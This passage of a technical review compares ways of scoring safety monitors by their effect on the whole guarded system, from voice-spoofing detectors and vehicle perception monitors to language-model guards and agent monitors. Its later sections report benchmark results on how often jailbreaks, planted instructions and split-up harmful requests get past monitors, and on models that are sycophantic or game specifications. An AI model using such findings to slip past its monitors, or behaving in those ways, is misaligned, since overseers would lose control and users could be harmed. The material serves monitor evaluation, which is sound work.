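| Single model S4 | 2.48% | 0.0485 | 0.1068 |

Of these systems, the t-DCF could have scored only the cascade. C1 and C2 were leading entries in the 2022 challenge, so their better results may reflect the effort put into them more than their design. The paper warns against using these results to pick the best architecture.

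S1 is better at telling account holders from fakes, with an EER of 0.58% against S2's 1.23%, and S2 is better at telling account holders from impostors. When fakes become rarer, rejecting impostors makes up a larger part of the job, so S2 overtakes S1.

The same experiments include a case where the a-DCF and the t-DCF point in opposite directions. When the verifier ran first with a very lenient threshold, the published error rates imply that it accepted about 80% of impostors. The countermeasure behind it could not catch them, since they were real people, and the a-DCF was 0.1492. The t-DCF was only 0.0226, lower than with a stricter verifier, apparently because the calculation left out C0, the cost of the verifier's own mistakes. (The paper prints 0.1492 for the stricter verifier too. That must be a misprint, because a system with its SASV-EER of 0.89% on this test could cost at most about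 0.025.)

Developers can use the a-DCF for training as well as testing. Because it is based on error counts, it changes in jumps, and ordinary training methods can't optimize it directly. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) uses a smooth approximation instead.

### A language model as the whole system

Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026), in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, used the a-DCF to compare a single language model with conventional pairs of detectors. They fine-tuned SALMONN, a model that accepts audio as well as text, to take an enrolment recording and a new one and classify the new one as the same speaker, a different speaker or a fake. They used the probability of "same speaker" as the final score, and tested the model on 20,000 pairs of recordings from ASVspoof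 5.

| System | EER | Minimum a-DCF |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 22% | 0.19 |
| Verifier and countermeasure, fixed thresholds | 14% | 0.31 |
| Verifier and countermeasure, decision tree | 13% | 0.32 |
| Verifier and countermeasure, combined scores | 14% | 0.41 |

The language model had the lowest a-DCF and the highest EER. Savelyeva and colleagues attribute the high EER to poorly calibrated answer probabilities, but recalibrating the scores would change neither number. The a-DCF's weights are a likelier reason that the two rankings differ. A percentage point of accepted fakes counts about five times as much as a point of accepted impostors, and the language model was by far the best at recognising fakes.

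The comparison demonstrates the metric reasonably well but is weak evidence for the language model. The researchers built the conventional systems themselves, and the best official entries of 2024 had costs of about 0.12 on the full test.

A single score also hides the reason for a rejection. In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep separate outputs for account holders, impostors and fakes, and combine them only at the end. A developer can then see which kind of evidence led to a rejection, and an operator can change the assumed share of fakes without retraining. When they lowered that share from 5% to 0.5%, adjusting the combination to match reduced the minimum a-DCF from 0.9246 to 0.8564. Either way, the system was only a little better than accepting everyone.

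### What follows for AI monitors

Neither metric's inventors tested a chatbot or a coding agent, so the following points are inferences from how the metrics work.

An a-DCF could compare a weaker model behind a filter with a strong model that refuses harmful requests by itself. The t-EER can't do this, because the strong model has no separate monitor whose error rates could go into the formula. The t-DCF can do it only if the evaluator invents a monitor that passes everything, which turns the formula into the a-DCF.

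Suppose that 1% of requests are plainly harmful and 0.1% are harmful but disguised. These error rates are invented:

| | Strong model alone | Weaker model with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused or failed | 6% | 15% |
| Plainly harmful requests fulfilled | 1% | 0.5% |
| Disguised harmful requests fulfilled | 20% | 4% |

If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a failed request, the loss per request is 0.074 for the strong model and 0.153 for the filtered one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the losses are 0.359 and 0.238. The losses are equal at a ratio of about 420. Testing the filter alone would not give a figure to compare with the strong model's loss.

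This calculation uses only final decisions, not scores. Savelyeva and colleagues reported only accuracy for versions of their model that reasoned in writing before answering, because the reasoning made the answer probabilities unreliable. They could still have calculated an actual cost from the three error rates. An evaluator needs scores only to find the minimum cost or to test other thresholds.

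For agents that misbehave on their own, the evaluator should again count outcomes per assigned task, because a rate per harmful action would not reflect how often an agent avoids such actions.

The concurrent t-EER is harder to apply to monitored chatbots because most chatbots have no refusal threshold that a tester can adjust. By adjusting only the monitor's threshold, the tester can make two of the three error rates equal, but the third will usually be different.

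Equal error rates are also a poor target when harm is rare and severe. *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (2026) restates the known result that, if both kinds of error are weighted equally and the scores are ideal log-likelihood ratios, the EER is the highest total error rate that any prior can produce. Under those conditions, a monitor with an EER of 5% would be wrong at most 5% of the time, but this bound doesn't account for how severe the errors are. If one task in 1,000 is harmful, an operator with no monitor is wrong only 0.1% of the time, yet those few errors may include a disaster.

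The imaginary bank has the same problem if only one call in 1,000 is fake. With the simulated detectors, operating at the concurrent t-EER would cost it 0.126 per call, more than the 0.110 it would lose by letting everyone in. The best pair of thresholds would cost about 0.05. For a severe harm, equal error rates would cause the opposite problem and let through far too much.

Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledge that balanced errors don't suit every application, and that the t-EER relies on thresholds chosen with hindsight. They recommend it for measuring how well a system separates the classes and for discarding weak models early. It could serve the same purposes in research on AI monitors, where nobody yet knows the costs.

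### What each metric requires

| Metric | Needs | Assumes | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER of the monitor | The monitor's scores | Both errors matter equally, whatever the guarded system does | One error rate at a threshold chosen with hindsight |
| DCF | The monitor's scores, costs and a prior | Every false pass costs the same | Expected cost of the monitor's errors |
| t-DCF | Error rates of both stages, costs and priors | A cascade in which both stages must accept, with independent errors | Expected cost of the cascade |
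| SASV-EER | One final score per case | The test set has the right mix of impostors and attacks | One error rate, which changes with that mix |
| Concurrent t-EER | Scores from both stages and two adjustable thresholds | The same cascade and independence as the t-DCF, and three equally important errors | One error rate, which doesn't change with the mix |
| a-DCF | One final score per case, or final decisions for the actual cost, plus costs and priors | Every error of the same kind costs the same | Expected cost of the whole system, not divided between stages |

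## Safety gained and usefulness lost in monitored perception systems

Engineers of drones and self-driving cars also learned to score a monitor by its effect on the whole system, but they began with the consequences of errors instead of their frequency. The system they guard is usually a perception model, such as a network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Some of its mistakes matter much more than others. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement may do no harm, while missing one on the road may be fatal. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares what happens to a vehicle with and without its monitor.

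### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The evaluator first needs two totals for each situation. The safety return, S, adds up how safe the vehicle is at every later moment, and the mission return, M, adds up its progress with its task. The evaluator estimates both for the model alone, for the model with its monitor, and for an ideal model that never misreads its surroundings. Averaging over all situations gives three measures:

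safety gain = average of [S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)]

residual hazard = average of [S(ideal model) − S(model with monitor)]

availability cost = average of [M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)]

Adding the first two cancels the term for the monitored system:

safety gain + residual hazard = average of [S(ideal model) − S(model alone)]

The safety gain is the hazard a monitor removes, and the residual hazard is what it leaves. Together they equal the original hazard, which the model's mistakes create without a monitor. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trips end in a collision without the monitor, 5 with it, and none with the ideal model. If each collision counts as −1, the safety gain is 0.015, the residual hazard is 0.005, and the original hazard is 0.020. If the monitor also prevents 50 trips from reaching their destination, the availability cost is 0.05.

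The safety gain can be negative, because an intervention may itself cause an accident. Nobody can calculate the exact returns for a real city, so evaluators approximate them with labelled test data or a simulator.

### The same monitors scored in two ways

Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on three use cases and scored each one twice, changing what counted as a hazard.

The image classification experiment used a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. The network classified 79% of the normal test images correctly. The experiment also used versions of the 10,000 test images with changed lighting, and tested two monitors that block images unlike the training data. One monitor used the classifier's internal features, and the other used features from an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

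If the hazard is a wrong classification that gets past the monitor, the results are:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to about 0.32, so the classifier was wrong on about 32% of the images. Dividing each monitor's safety gain by this figure shows that the autoencoder monitor blocked 57% of the errors and the classifier-based monitor blocked 23%. The autoencoder monitor also blocked 45% of the correct answers, and the classifier-based monitor blocked 23%. The classifier-based monitor therefore did no better than blocking images at random. Its safety gain is positive only because this scoring method treats every block as safe.

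The alternative scoring treats every image with altered lighting as a hazard, even if the classifier gets it right. Under this scoring, the autoencoder monitor has a much higher safety gain than the other monitor. But the scoring ignores the classifier's answers, so a monitor would get the same result whether the classifier was perfect or useless.

The driving test consisted of 53 simulations in the simulator CARLA, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the test car brakes if its detector finds someone in the danger zone. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if detected objects appear too suddenly to be plausible.

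The third use case is a drone that has lost track of its position and must land in a city. A network labels each part of a low-resolution image as road, building, tree and so on, and proposes circular landing zones without roads or buildings. The monitor checks these zones again at full resolution. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 420 images, made from 70 originals and five kinds of disturbance. The test had no availability cost, because the only aim of an emergency landing is to protect people.

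| Use case | What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | an error by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Driving | a collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Landing | a proposed zone with unsafe ground | 0.805 | 0.195 | – | 81% |
| Landing | danger at the place where the drone lands | 0.108 | 0.212 | – | 34% |

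Both monitors look much worse when the evaluator scores what happens to the vehicle. In the driving test, one false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run, so false alarms in 6.5% of frames cut the driving by 80%. The collision figures correspond to about eight accidents in 53 runs, and the monitor prevented about four of them. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, and the simulation assumes the car can stop instantly.

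With these figures, the driving monitor is never the best choice. It would be better than no monitor only if a collision were at least as bad as losing about 11 whole runs. But if a collision were worse than losing about 2.7 runs, leaving the car parked would be better than using the monitor, because it would prevent all the collisions while giving up at most another fifth of the driving. The runs were deliberately difficult, so this doesn't show whether monitors are worth using in ordinary traffic.

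The landing monitor did worse on the second measure because rejecting a good zone can be dangerous. If the only safe zone scores 0.9 and the drone parachutes onto a road instead, which scores 0, the safety gain for that image is −0.9. A test that only counts how many unsafe zones the monitor catches does not measure this loss.

Guerin and colleagues say that a monitor's score is valid only for the model and operating conditions used in the test. They doubt that a realistic evaluation for critical systems can be independent of the model or the conditions. Their results support specifying the conditions, because the harm from rejecting a landing zone depends on what other zones are nearby. They did not test the same monitor with several models, so they give less direct evidence about how much its score varies between models.

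### An intervention milder than stopping

The driving monitor lost so much availability partly because it could only stop the car. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard that adjusts the car's commands instead. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at high speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the closest command that satisfies all five.

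At a red light, for instance, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop, which is √(2 × braking rate × distance). With 10 metres left and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that speed is 10 metres per second, and the car must brake only if it is going faster. The obstacle rule also checks whether an object is on the car's planned path, so that the guard doesn't brake for every parked car at the kerb.

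In simulated tests of rare situations, the guard raised the driving model's success rate by 15% and, in the best result, reduced safety-critical collisions by 53%. The overall driving score stayed the same. The researchers compared the unchanged model with and without the guard, so the drop in collisions is close to a safety gain.

The guard gets much of its information about the scene from the driving model. If the model doesn't recognise a red light, the guard may well miss it too. Radar offers a partly separate check for solid obstacles, including objects the model never learned to recognise.

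### Unusual inputs are not the same as errors

Many perception monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. Researchers often test such a monitor by mixing normal images with unusual ones and measuring how well it separates them. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that the test should measure how well the monitor finds the model's errors, since a model may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

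Brightening CIFAR-10 images illustrates the difference. In the experiment, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. There is no obvious level at which the images become "unusual".

Suppose an evaluator mixes 1,000 original images with 1,000 brightened ones, and a perfect detector of brightened images blocks all of the latter:

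| Brightened images | Share of the classifier's errors blocked | Share of blocks that stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest level | 76% | 20% |
| Strongest level | 91% | 62% |

At the mildest level, the detector blocks about four correct answers for every error it blocks and lets through 63 errors on ordinary images, even though it would get a perfect score on a standard out-of-distribution test.

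Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of this kind in 54 scenarios, using two network designs and 27 sets of unusual images. The sets included new kinds of object, changes such as blur, and adversarial attacks, which are small alterations meant to fool the model. Even with new kinds of object, which should be the best case because the model has no correct label for them, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half of the scenarios. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or attacked, and it blocked many correct answers.

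They then compared six real monitors and found that the two tests ranked them differently. For example, Outside-the-Box was clearly the best monitor at catching the model's errors, but the out-of-distribution test did not show this. Developers usually build such monitors from all the training images, including those that the model misclassifies. Leaving out the misclassified images takes very little effort, and it slightly raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught, from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

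Looking for unusual inputs still makes sense in live operation, where the correct answers are often unavailable. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes changes in the data as a common substitute for errors for this reason. The reason doesn't apply to a test set with known answers. Ferreira and colleagues recommend scoring monitors on errors and including every threat identified in the safety analysis, since a monitor may catch errors well in fog but poorly under attack.

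### Better classifiers with worse-looking error detectors

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The share of cases it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk. The confidence score acts as a monitor of the model's errors, and an error made with confidence above the threshold is a silent failure.

Researchers often evaluate the confidence score by the area under the ROC curve, which here measures how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. This area does not depend on how many errors the classifier makes, so it can fall when the classifier improves, as a small invented example shows.

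An old classifier gets 20 of 100 images wrong. Ten of these images are blurry, and the classifier gives them lower confidence than any image it gets right. The other ten errors have the same distribution of confidence as the correct answers, so confidence cannot distinguish them. A new classifier gets the blurry images right, with confidence typical of correct answers, and its results on the other 90 images are the same.

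| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 images | 20 | 10 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Expected silent failures when it answers 90 images | 10 | 9 |

The new classifier is better at every level of coverage, but its confidence score now looks useless because the errors that were easy to detect are gone.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that many methods for estimating confidence alter how the classifier learns, so in real comparisons each method in effect creates its own test set of errors. One common measure, average precision with errors as the positive class, is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

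They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower values are better. In the example, the new classifier lowers the AURC from 0.116 to 0.100, which correctly shows an improvement.

One of their comparisons involves ConfidNet, an additional network trained to estimate confidence, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the answers. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the results were:

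| | ConfidNet | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| AURC | 0.0727 | 0.0670 |

ConfidNet was better at detecting its classifier's errors, but dropout produced the better system overall because it prevented enough errors to outweigh that advantage. Jaeger and colleagues found that, across a realistic range of data, none of the more elaborate methods they tested consistently beat a simple baseline that uses the classifier's highest class probability as its confidence.

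### Two ways to average over thresholds

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. Selective risk is the number of silent failures divided by the number of answers. If the most confident answer is wrong, the risk is 100% when the model gives only that answer, 50% when it gives two, and so on, so one unlucky case can dominate the average.

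They propose dividing by all cases instead, including those the model declines to answer. The result is the generalized risk, the probability that a case is both wrong and accepted. Averaging it over coverage gives the AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

Here A is the area under the ROC curve for detecting errors. The AUGRC is the probability that, of two randomly drawn predictions, both are wrong, or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers the AUGRC. It is 0.060 for the old classifier above and 0.050 for the new one.

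AURC can prefer a classifier that is worse on both counts. In this invented example, two classifiers each make 20 predictions, ranked from the most confident to the least:

| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1 and 20 | 9, 10 and 11 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| AURC | 0.182 | 0.116 |
| AUGRC | 0.053 | 0.083 |

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC favoured one method over another that had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better. This was mainly because the more accurate method had very high confidence in a few of its 446 errors, which were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

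These are good reasons to prefer AUGRC for general comparisons, but Y can still be the better choice for some operators. If the model answers only the eight most confident cases, Y makes no mistakes and X makes one. Like the area under the ROC curve, AUGRC averages over thresholds that an operator may never use. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only the relevant range in such cases, and an operator who already has a threshold can measure the risk at that threshold.

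### What the tandem cost needs and what it leaves out

For a classifier whose errors all do equal harm, these measures contain the same quantities as a cost function:

residual hazard = generalized risk = model's error rate × false-pass rate

availability cost = model's accuracy × false-block rate

The detection cost function weights silent errors and lost correct answers by how bad each is. The prior here is the model's own error rate, so it changes whenever the developer improves the model. In the classification test, the function favours the autoencoder monitor only if a silent error is between about 1.7 and 2.7 times as bad as a lost correct answer. Below that range, the operator should use no monitor, and above it the operator should discard every answer. The classifier-based monitor is never the best choice by this measure.

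The measures differ more from the tandem cost when harm comes in degrees. The tandem cost for AI monitors uses an average harm for each kind of case, whereas the safety return can give every outcome its own value. In the landing test, unsafe ground scores 0, and acceptable ground scores higher the safer it is. The evaluator can also count the danger a block creates. Rejecting one of five good landing zones may do no harm, while rejecting the only good one may put the drone on a road. A single average harm for blocks would hide this difference. AURC and AUGRC can also use graded errors, but they assign no harm to declined cases, so they do not measure the harm a refusal causes.

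This flexibility requires a model of consequences. The bank in the earlier example could calculate its tandem cost from a few error rates, but the driving test needed a simulator that could repeat the same scene with and without the monitor. The simulator's results also depend on assumptions that counting detection errors cannot check. If the real car needs 20 metres to stop and the simulated car needs less, a monitor that prevented a collision in the simulator may raise its alarm too late on the road.

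Safety gain and availability cost also do not determine how much lost work a given amount of safety is worth. An operator still has to decide this before choosing between a safer monitor and a less disruptive one.

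## Joint tests of language-model guards and agent monitors

Tests of language-model monitors vary in how much of the cascade they run. Some give a monitor labelled transcripts and check its verdicts against the labels. Others run the monitor with a working chatbot or robot and measure the outcomes. Very few include the person who has to read an alarm and act on it.

### Monitors scored on fixed transcripts

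AutoMonitor-Bench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, pairs each harmful response with a benign one. The pairs fall into three groups: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task. To collect sycophantic answers, the researchers asked a model a question with a known answer, then added a hint toward a wrong one. They kept only the cases where the model was right before the hint and wrong after.

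Monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of misbehaviour, depending on the language model used. Safety violations were the easiest to catch. Requiring monitors to quote evidence helped them catch more of these violations, but they also flagged more innocent responses. Monitors missed many cases of sycophancy but raised few false alarms about it.

Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour could make it worse at catching another. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on safety violations in code, which cut its miss rate on them from 59% to zero. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. This is one more reason to keep a separate false-pass rate for each kind of misbehaviour.

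This benchmark doesn't run a guarded system, so it counts every miss equally. Missing insecure code that a later test would reject lowers a monitor's score as much as missing insecure code that is about to go live.

Pramod and colleagues' test is somewhat closer to deployment because it uses about 6,200 transcripts of an agent at work, although a language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools. The monitor reads each transcript as it unfolds but never interrupts it. The table shows how four monitors performed when a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The last two columns give results with false alarms limited to at most 10% of benign runs.

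| What the monitor does | Area under the curve | Harmful runs flagged | First flag within the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, judges the intent of the requests | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extracts suspicious quotes, then judges them | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |

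The monitor in the first row had the highest area under the curve of the seven in the main comparison but came sixth on timing. Much of this drop in rank comes from the scoring rule, which gives no credit for an early flag. The monitor often flagged the user's message just before the window opened, and it did about as well as the one in the second row once the researchers adjusted for this. Its failure on planted instructions is harder to attribute to the scoring rule. Its area under the curve on that test was 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the monitor that judged actions scored 0.985.

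The benchmark also includes 1,644 copies of harmful runs in which the agent refuses to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs with most of the language models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms. In a cascade, a flag that ends the conversation does the user little harm, because the agent has already declined to continue, but a flag that sends the transcript to a reviewer wastes the reviewer's time.

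### Filters in front of two chatbots

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 configurations of monitors with two guarded models and nine kinds of jailbreak. Both models are old, but they make a useful pair because one refuses much more than the other. Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average against Llama-3-8B and 64.9% against Vicuna-13B. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest of five grades for harmfulness.

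The researchers report how many attacks got past each monitor and how many succeeded against monitor and model together, so the monitors can be ranked by either count. For the seven monitors that check only the prompt, before the model sees it, the two rankings are identical with both guarded models. On this evidence, a standalone false-pass rate is a decent guide to which prompt filter stops more attacks.

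The share of attacks that a filter lets through on its own is a poor guide to how much the difference between filters matters. One version of a filter called SelfDefend let through about 43% of attacks, and Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard let through about 60%. When the filters guarded Vicuna, 24.0% and 34.3% of attacks succeeded, but when they guarded Llama-3, the figures were 16.0% and 16.3%. SelfDefend also blocked 22% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, far more than Prompt Guard did. An operator of Llama-3 who chose SelfDefend would therefore lose a lot of legitimate work for almost no extra safety, while an operator of Vicuna might reasonably choose it. The invented example of the lenient and strict monitors shows the same reversal.

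The results also make it possible to check whether monitor and model fail independently. One of the nine attacks is a fixed set of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. Without a monitor, 7.8% of them succeeded against Llama-3 and 47.4% against Vicuna. If failures are independent, the expected success rate with a monitor is the rate without one multiplied by the share of prompts the monitor let through.

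| Monitor | Guarded model | Prompts passed | Success expected under independence | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | Llama-3 | 56.3% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | Vicuna | 56.3% | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| SelfDefend | Llama-3 | 26.7% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| SelfDefend | Vicuna | 26.2% | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| GradSafe | Llama-3 | 59.9% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| GradSafe | Vicuna | 99.4% | 47.1% | 47.1% |

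Llama Guard let through the same share of the same prompts in both tests. There was more harm with Llama-3, and less with Vicuna, than would be expected if the guard's errors were independent of the model's. A likely reason is that Llama Guard catches the more blatant prompts, which Llama-3 would have refused anyway and Vicuna would have answered. If so, whether a monitor's errors are correlated with those of the model it guards depends on the model.

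GradSafe did worst. With Llama-3, it blocked 401 of the 1,000 prompts, but successful attacks fell only from 78 to 77. It examines the guarded model's own gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its parameters. It therefore probably flags the prompts that Llama-3 itself treats as unsafe and already refuses. On another attack, it blocked 58 of 100 prompts but none of the ten that worked. GradSafe in front of Llama-3 comes very close to the worst case described earlier, a monitor that passes every task that would end in harm.

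Three of the study's nine attacks search for new prompts on each run, so their results vary. One filter blocked none of the prompts from the attack TAP, yet TAP succeeded against Vicuna 83% of the time with that filter and 53% without it. Blocking can't explain that difference, and small gaps between monitors' averages may also be noise.

The other problem concerns monitors that read the model's answer instead of the prompt. For these, the share of attacks that got past the monitor equals the share that succeeded, for every attack and both models, so the first figure must already take account of whether the model gave a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues rank the answer-checking version of the monitor GuardReasoner first by the share of attacks that got past it, at 14.1%, ahead of the prompt-checking version at 28.0%. This compares a joint result for the answer-checking version with a standalone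 result for the prompt-checking one. By the share of attacks that succeeded, the prompt-checking version was slightly better, at 13.5%.

They also combine attack success, delay, memory use, false blocks and the share of attacks the guard passes into one score by rescaling each from 0 to 1 and averaging. The prompt-checking version of GuardReasoner, which let the fewest attacks succeed, ranks last of the 13. A filter that looks for unnaturally worded prompts ranks above it, although 23.9% of attacks on Llama-3 succeeded with that filter and 23.7% without it. Averaging still sets a trade-off between the measures, because it gives the whole range of memory use the same weight as the whole range of attack success. Few operators would agree to that weighting.

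### A household robot under attack

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* follows a simulated household robot until it finishes its task or does damage. The benchmark uses 300 safe and 300 unsafe instructions and disguises the unsafe ones with five kinds of jailbreak. Its bypass rate is the share of attacks in which the monitor never intervenes, and its hazard rate is the share in which the harmful result, such as a fire, occurs.

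With GPT-4o planning the robot's actions, the rankings of the 12 monitor configurations by bypass rate and by hazard rate mostly agree. The main exception is RoboGuard, which ranks last by bypass rate, at 82%, but seventh by hazard rate, at 24%. When RoboGuard rejects a plan, it asks the robot's planner for a safer one. The benchmark's explanation for the difference in rank is that these requests steer the robot away from harm.

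The results support that explanation but cast doubt on the bypass rate. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboGuard intervened in only 7.3% of attacks by this measure, yet the hazard rate fell by 18.2 percentage points. Even if every one of those interventions prevented harm, they could have lowered the hazard rate by at most 7.3 points. Unless the runs varied a great deal by chance, the bypass rate must include some runs in which RoboGuard rejected a first plan and passed a revised one. Counting repaired plans as missed attacks will underrate any monitor that repairs plans.

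RoboSafe, which checks each action just before the robot performs it, has the opposite problem. Under one attack, it never intervened in 4.01% of runs, but 4.35% of runs ended in harm. Some harm therefore occurred in runs where it did intervene, presumably too late or without redirecting the robot to something safe.

For the other monitors that judge instructions or plans, multiplying the bypass rate by the hazard rate without a monitor (47.7% with GPT-4o) gives a figure within four percentage points of the observed hazard rate. Most of the observed rates are slightly higher than predicted. Treating bypass and hazard as independent is a tolerable approximation for these monitors, but not for GradSafe.

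RoboSafe had the lowest hazard rate with both planners but blocked 91% of safe instructions with GPT-4o and 75% with DeepSeek. Since the benchmark reports outcomes on both safe and unsafe instructions, its results can go straight into a joint cost. With DeepSeek as the planner, the options include:

| | Safe tasks completed | Attacks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard, reading the instruction | 59.2% | 17.7% |
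| RoboSafe | 20.7% | 15.1% |
| Robot switched off | 0% | 0% |

If one instruction in 100 is an attack, having no monitor is the best option as long as a harmful outcome is less than about 11 times as bad as a lost task. Llama Guard is best from there to about 330 times, and beyond that it is best to switch the robot off. RoboSafe is never the best choice, even though it would rank first on defence alone. Its defence is only slightly better than Llama Guard's, and if harm is bad enough to justify the extra tasks RoboSafe loses, switching the robot off is better still.

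Changing the planner also changed how well some monitors worked. The hazard rate with MADRA, in which several language-model agents debate each instruction, rose from 13.4% with GPT-4o to 24.6% with DeepSeek, and MADRA fell from second place to eighth. Without a monitor, DeepSeek was the safer planner. The benchmark's combined ranking, which averages five measures, doesn't show this change because it puts all 12 configurations in the same order for both planners.

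Llama Guard and EMBGuard missed more attacks and blocked fewer safe instructions when given a camera image as well as text. The benchmark paper attributes this to household images diluting the signal of danger. That may be right, but a more lenient threshold would also produce both changes. These monitors gave only verdicts, so an evaluator can't compare their performance with and without the image at the same false-block rate to find out whether the image made them worse at telling danger from safety.

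### Monitors that advise or rewrite

A monitor that explains its alarm can affect what the agent does next. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, tested this on household tasks that contain one risky step. In their example, an agent is about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it. A monitor names the type of risk (electrical) and the specific hazard (the blender in the sink). The agent then proposes its next action, and the researchers check whether it matches the precaution they annotated, which here is moving the blender.

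| What the monitor got right | Agent chose the right precaution |
|---|---|
| Risk type and hazard | 90.4% |
| Hazard only | 78.5% |
| Risk type only | 58.6% |
| Neither | 28.4% |

Under an ordinary detection score, an alarm in any of these rows would count as equally correct. Monitors also often got the details wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 88% of risky steps, the largest share of any monitor tested, but named the right hazard only about a third of the time. It also flagged many safe steps, so only 22% of its alarms were correct.

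The fall from 90% to 28% may overstate the effect of a bad explanation. The researchers sorted the steps by whether the monitor had understood them, and steps that confuse a monitor may also confuse the agent. Giving the agent correct and incorrect explanations of the same step would separate the two effects. Choi and colleagues don't break down the agents' choices by monitor in their main results, so readers can't tell from those results whether the monitor with the best detection score also led to the best actions.

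A monitor can also change the guarded agent's work. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) present DeepResearchGuard, which monitors agents that search the web and write reports. It checks the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. It stops the work if it finds severe harm and rewrites the material if the problem is milder. They tested it on 828 requests with five guarded models, using o4-mini as the monitor.

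| Guarded model | Defence success without monitor | With monitor | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 57.4% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 45.7% | 58.1% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4% | 61.0% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 54.0% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 32.4% | 53.7% | 32% |

GPT-5 was the safest model without the monitor but the third safest with it. If the monitor's failures were independent of the models', it would have removed about the same share of each model's failures. It removed a smaller share of GPT-5's, probably because the requests that got past GPT-5 were also harder for the monitor to recognise. Using o4-mini to guard another copy of o4-mini did not visibly worsen the results in this comparison.

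The monitor also lowered the rate of unnecessary refusals for four of the five models. For o4-mini, the rate fell from about 14% to 6%. Blocking requests cannot reduce refusals, so the improvement must come from rewriting or from some other change to how the system handles requests. A false-block rate measured on the monitor alone would not have shown this benefit.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept o4-mini as the guarded model and changed the monitor:

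| Monitor | Defence success | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 53.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 3.7% |

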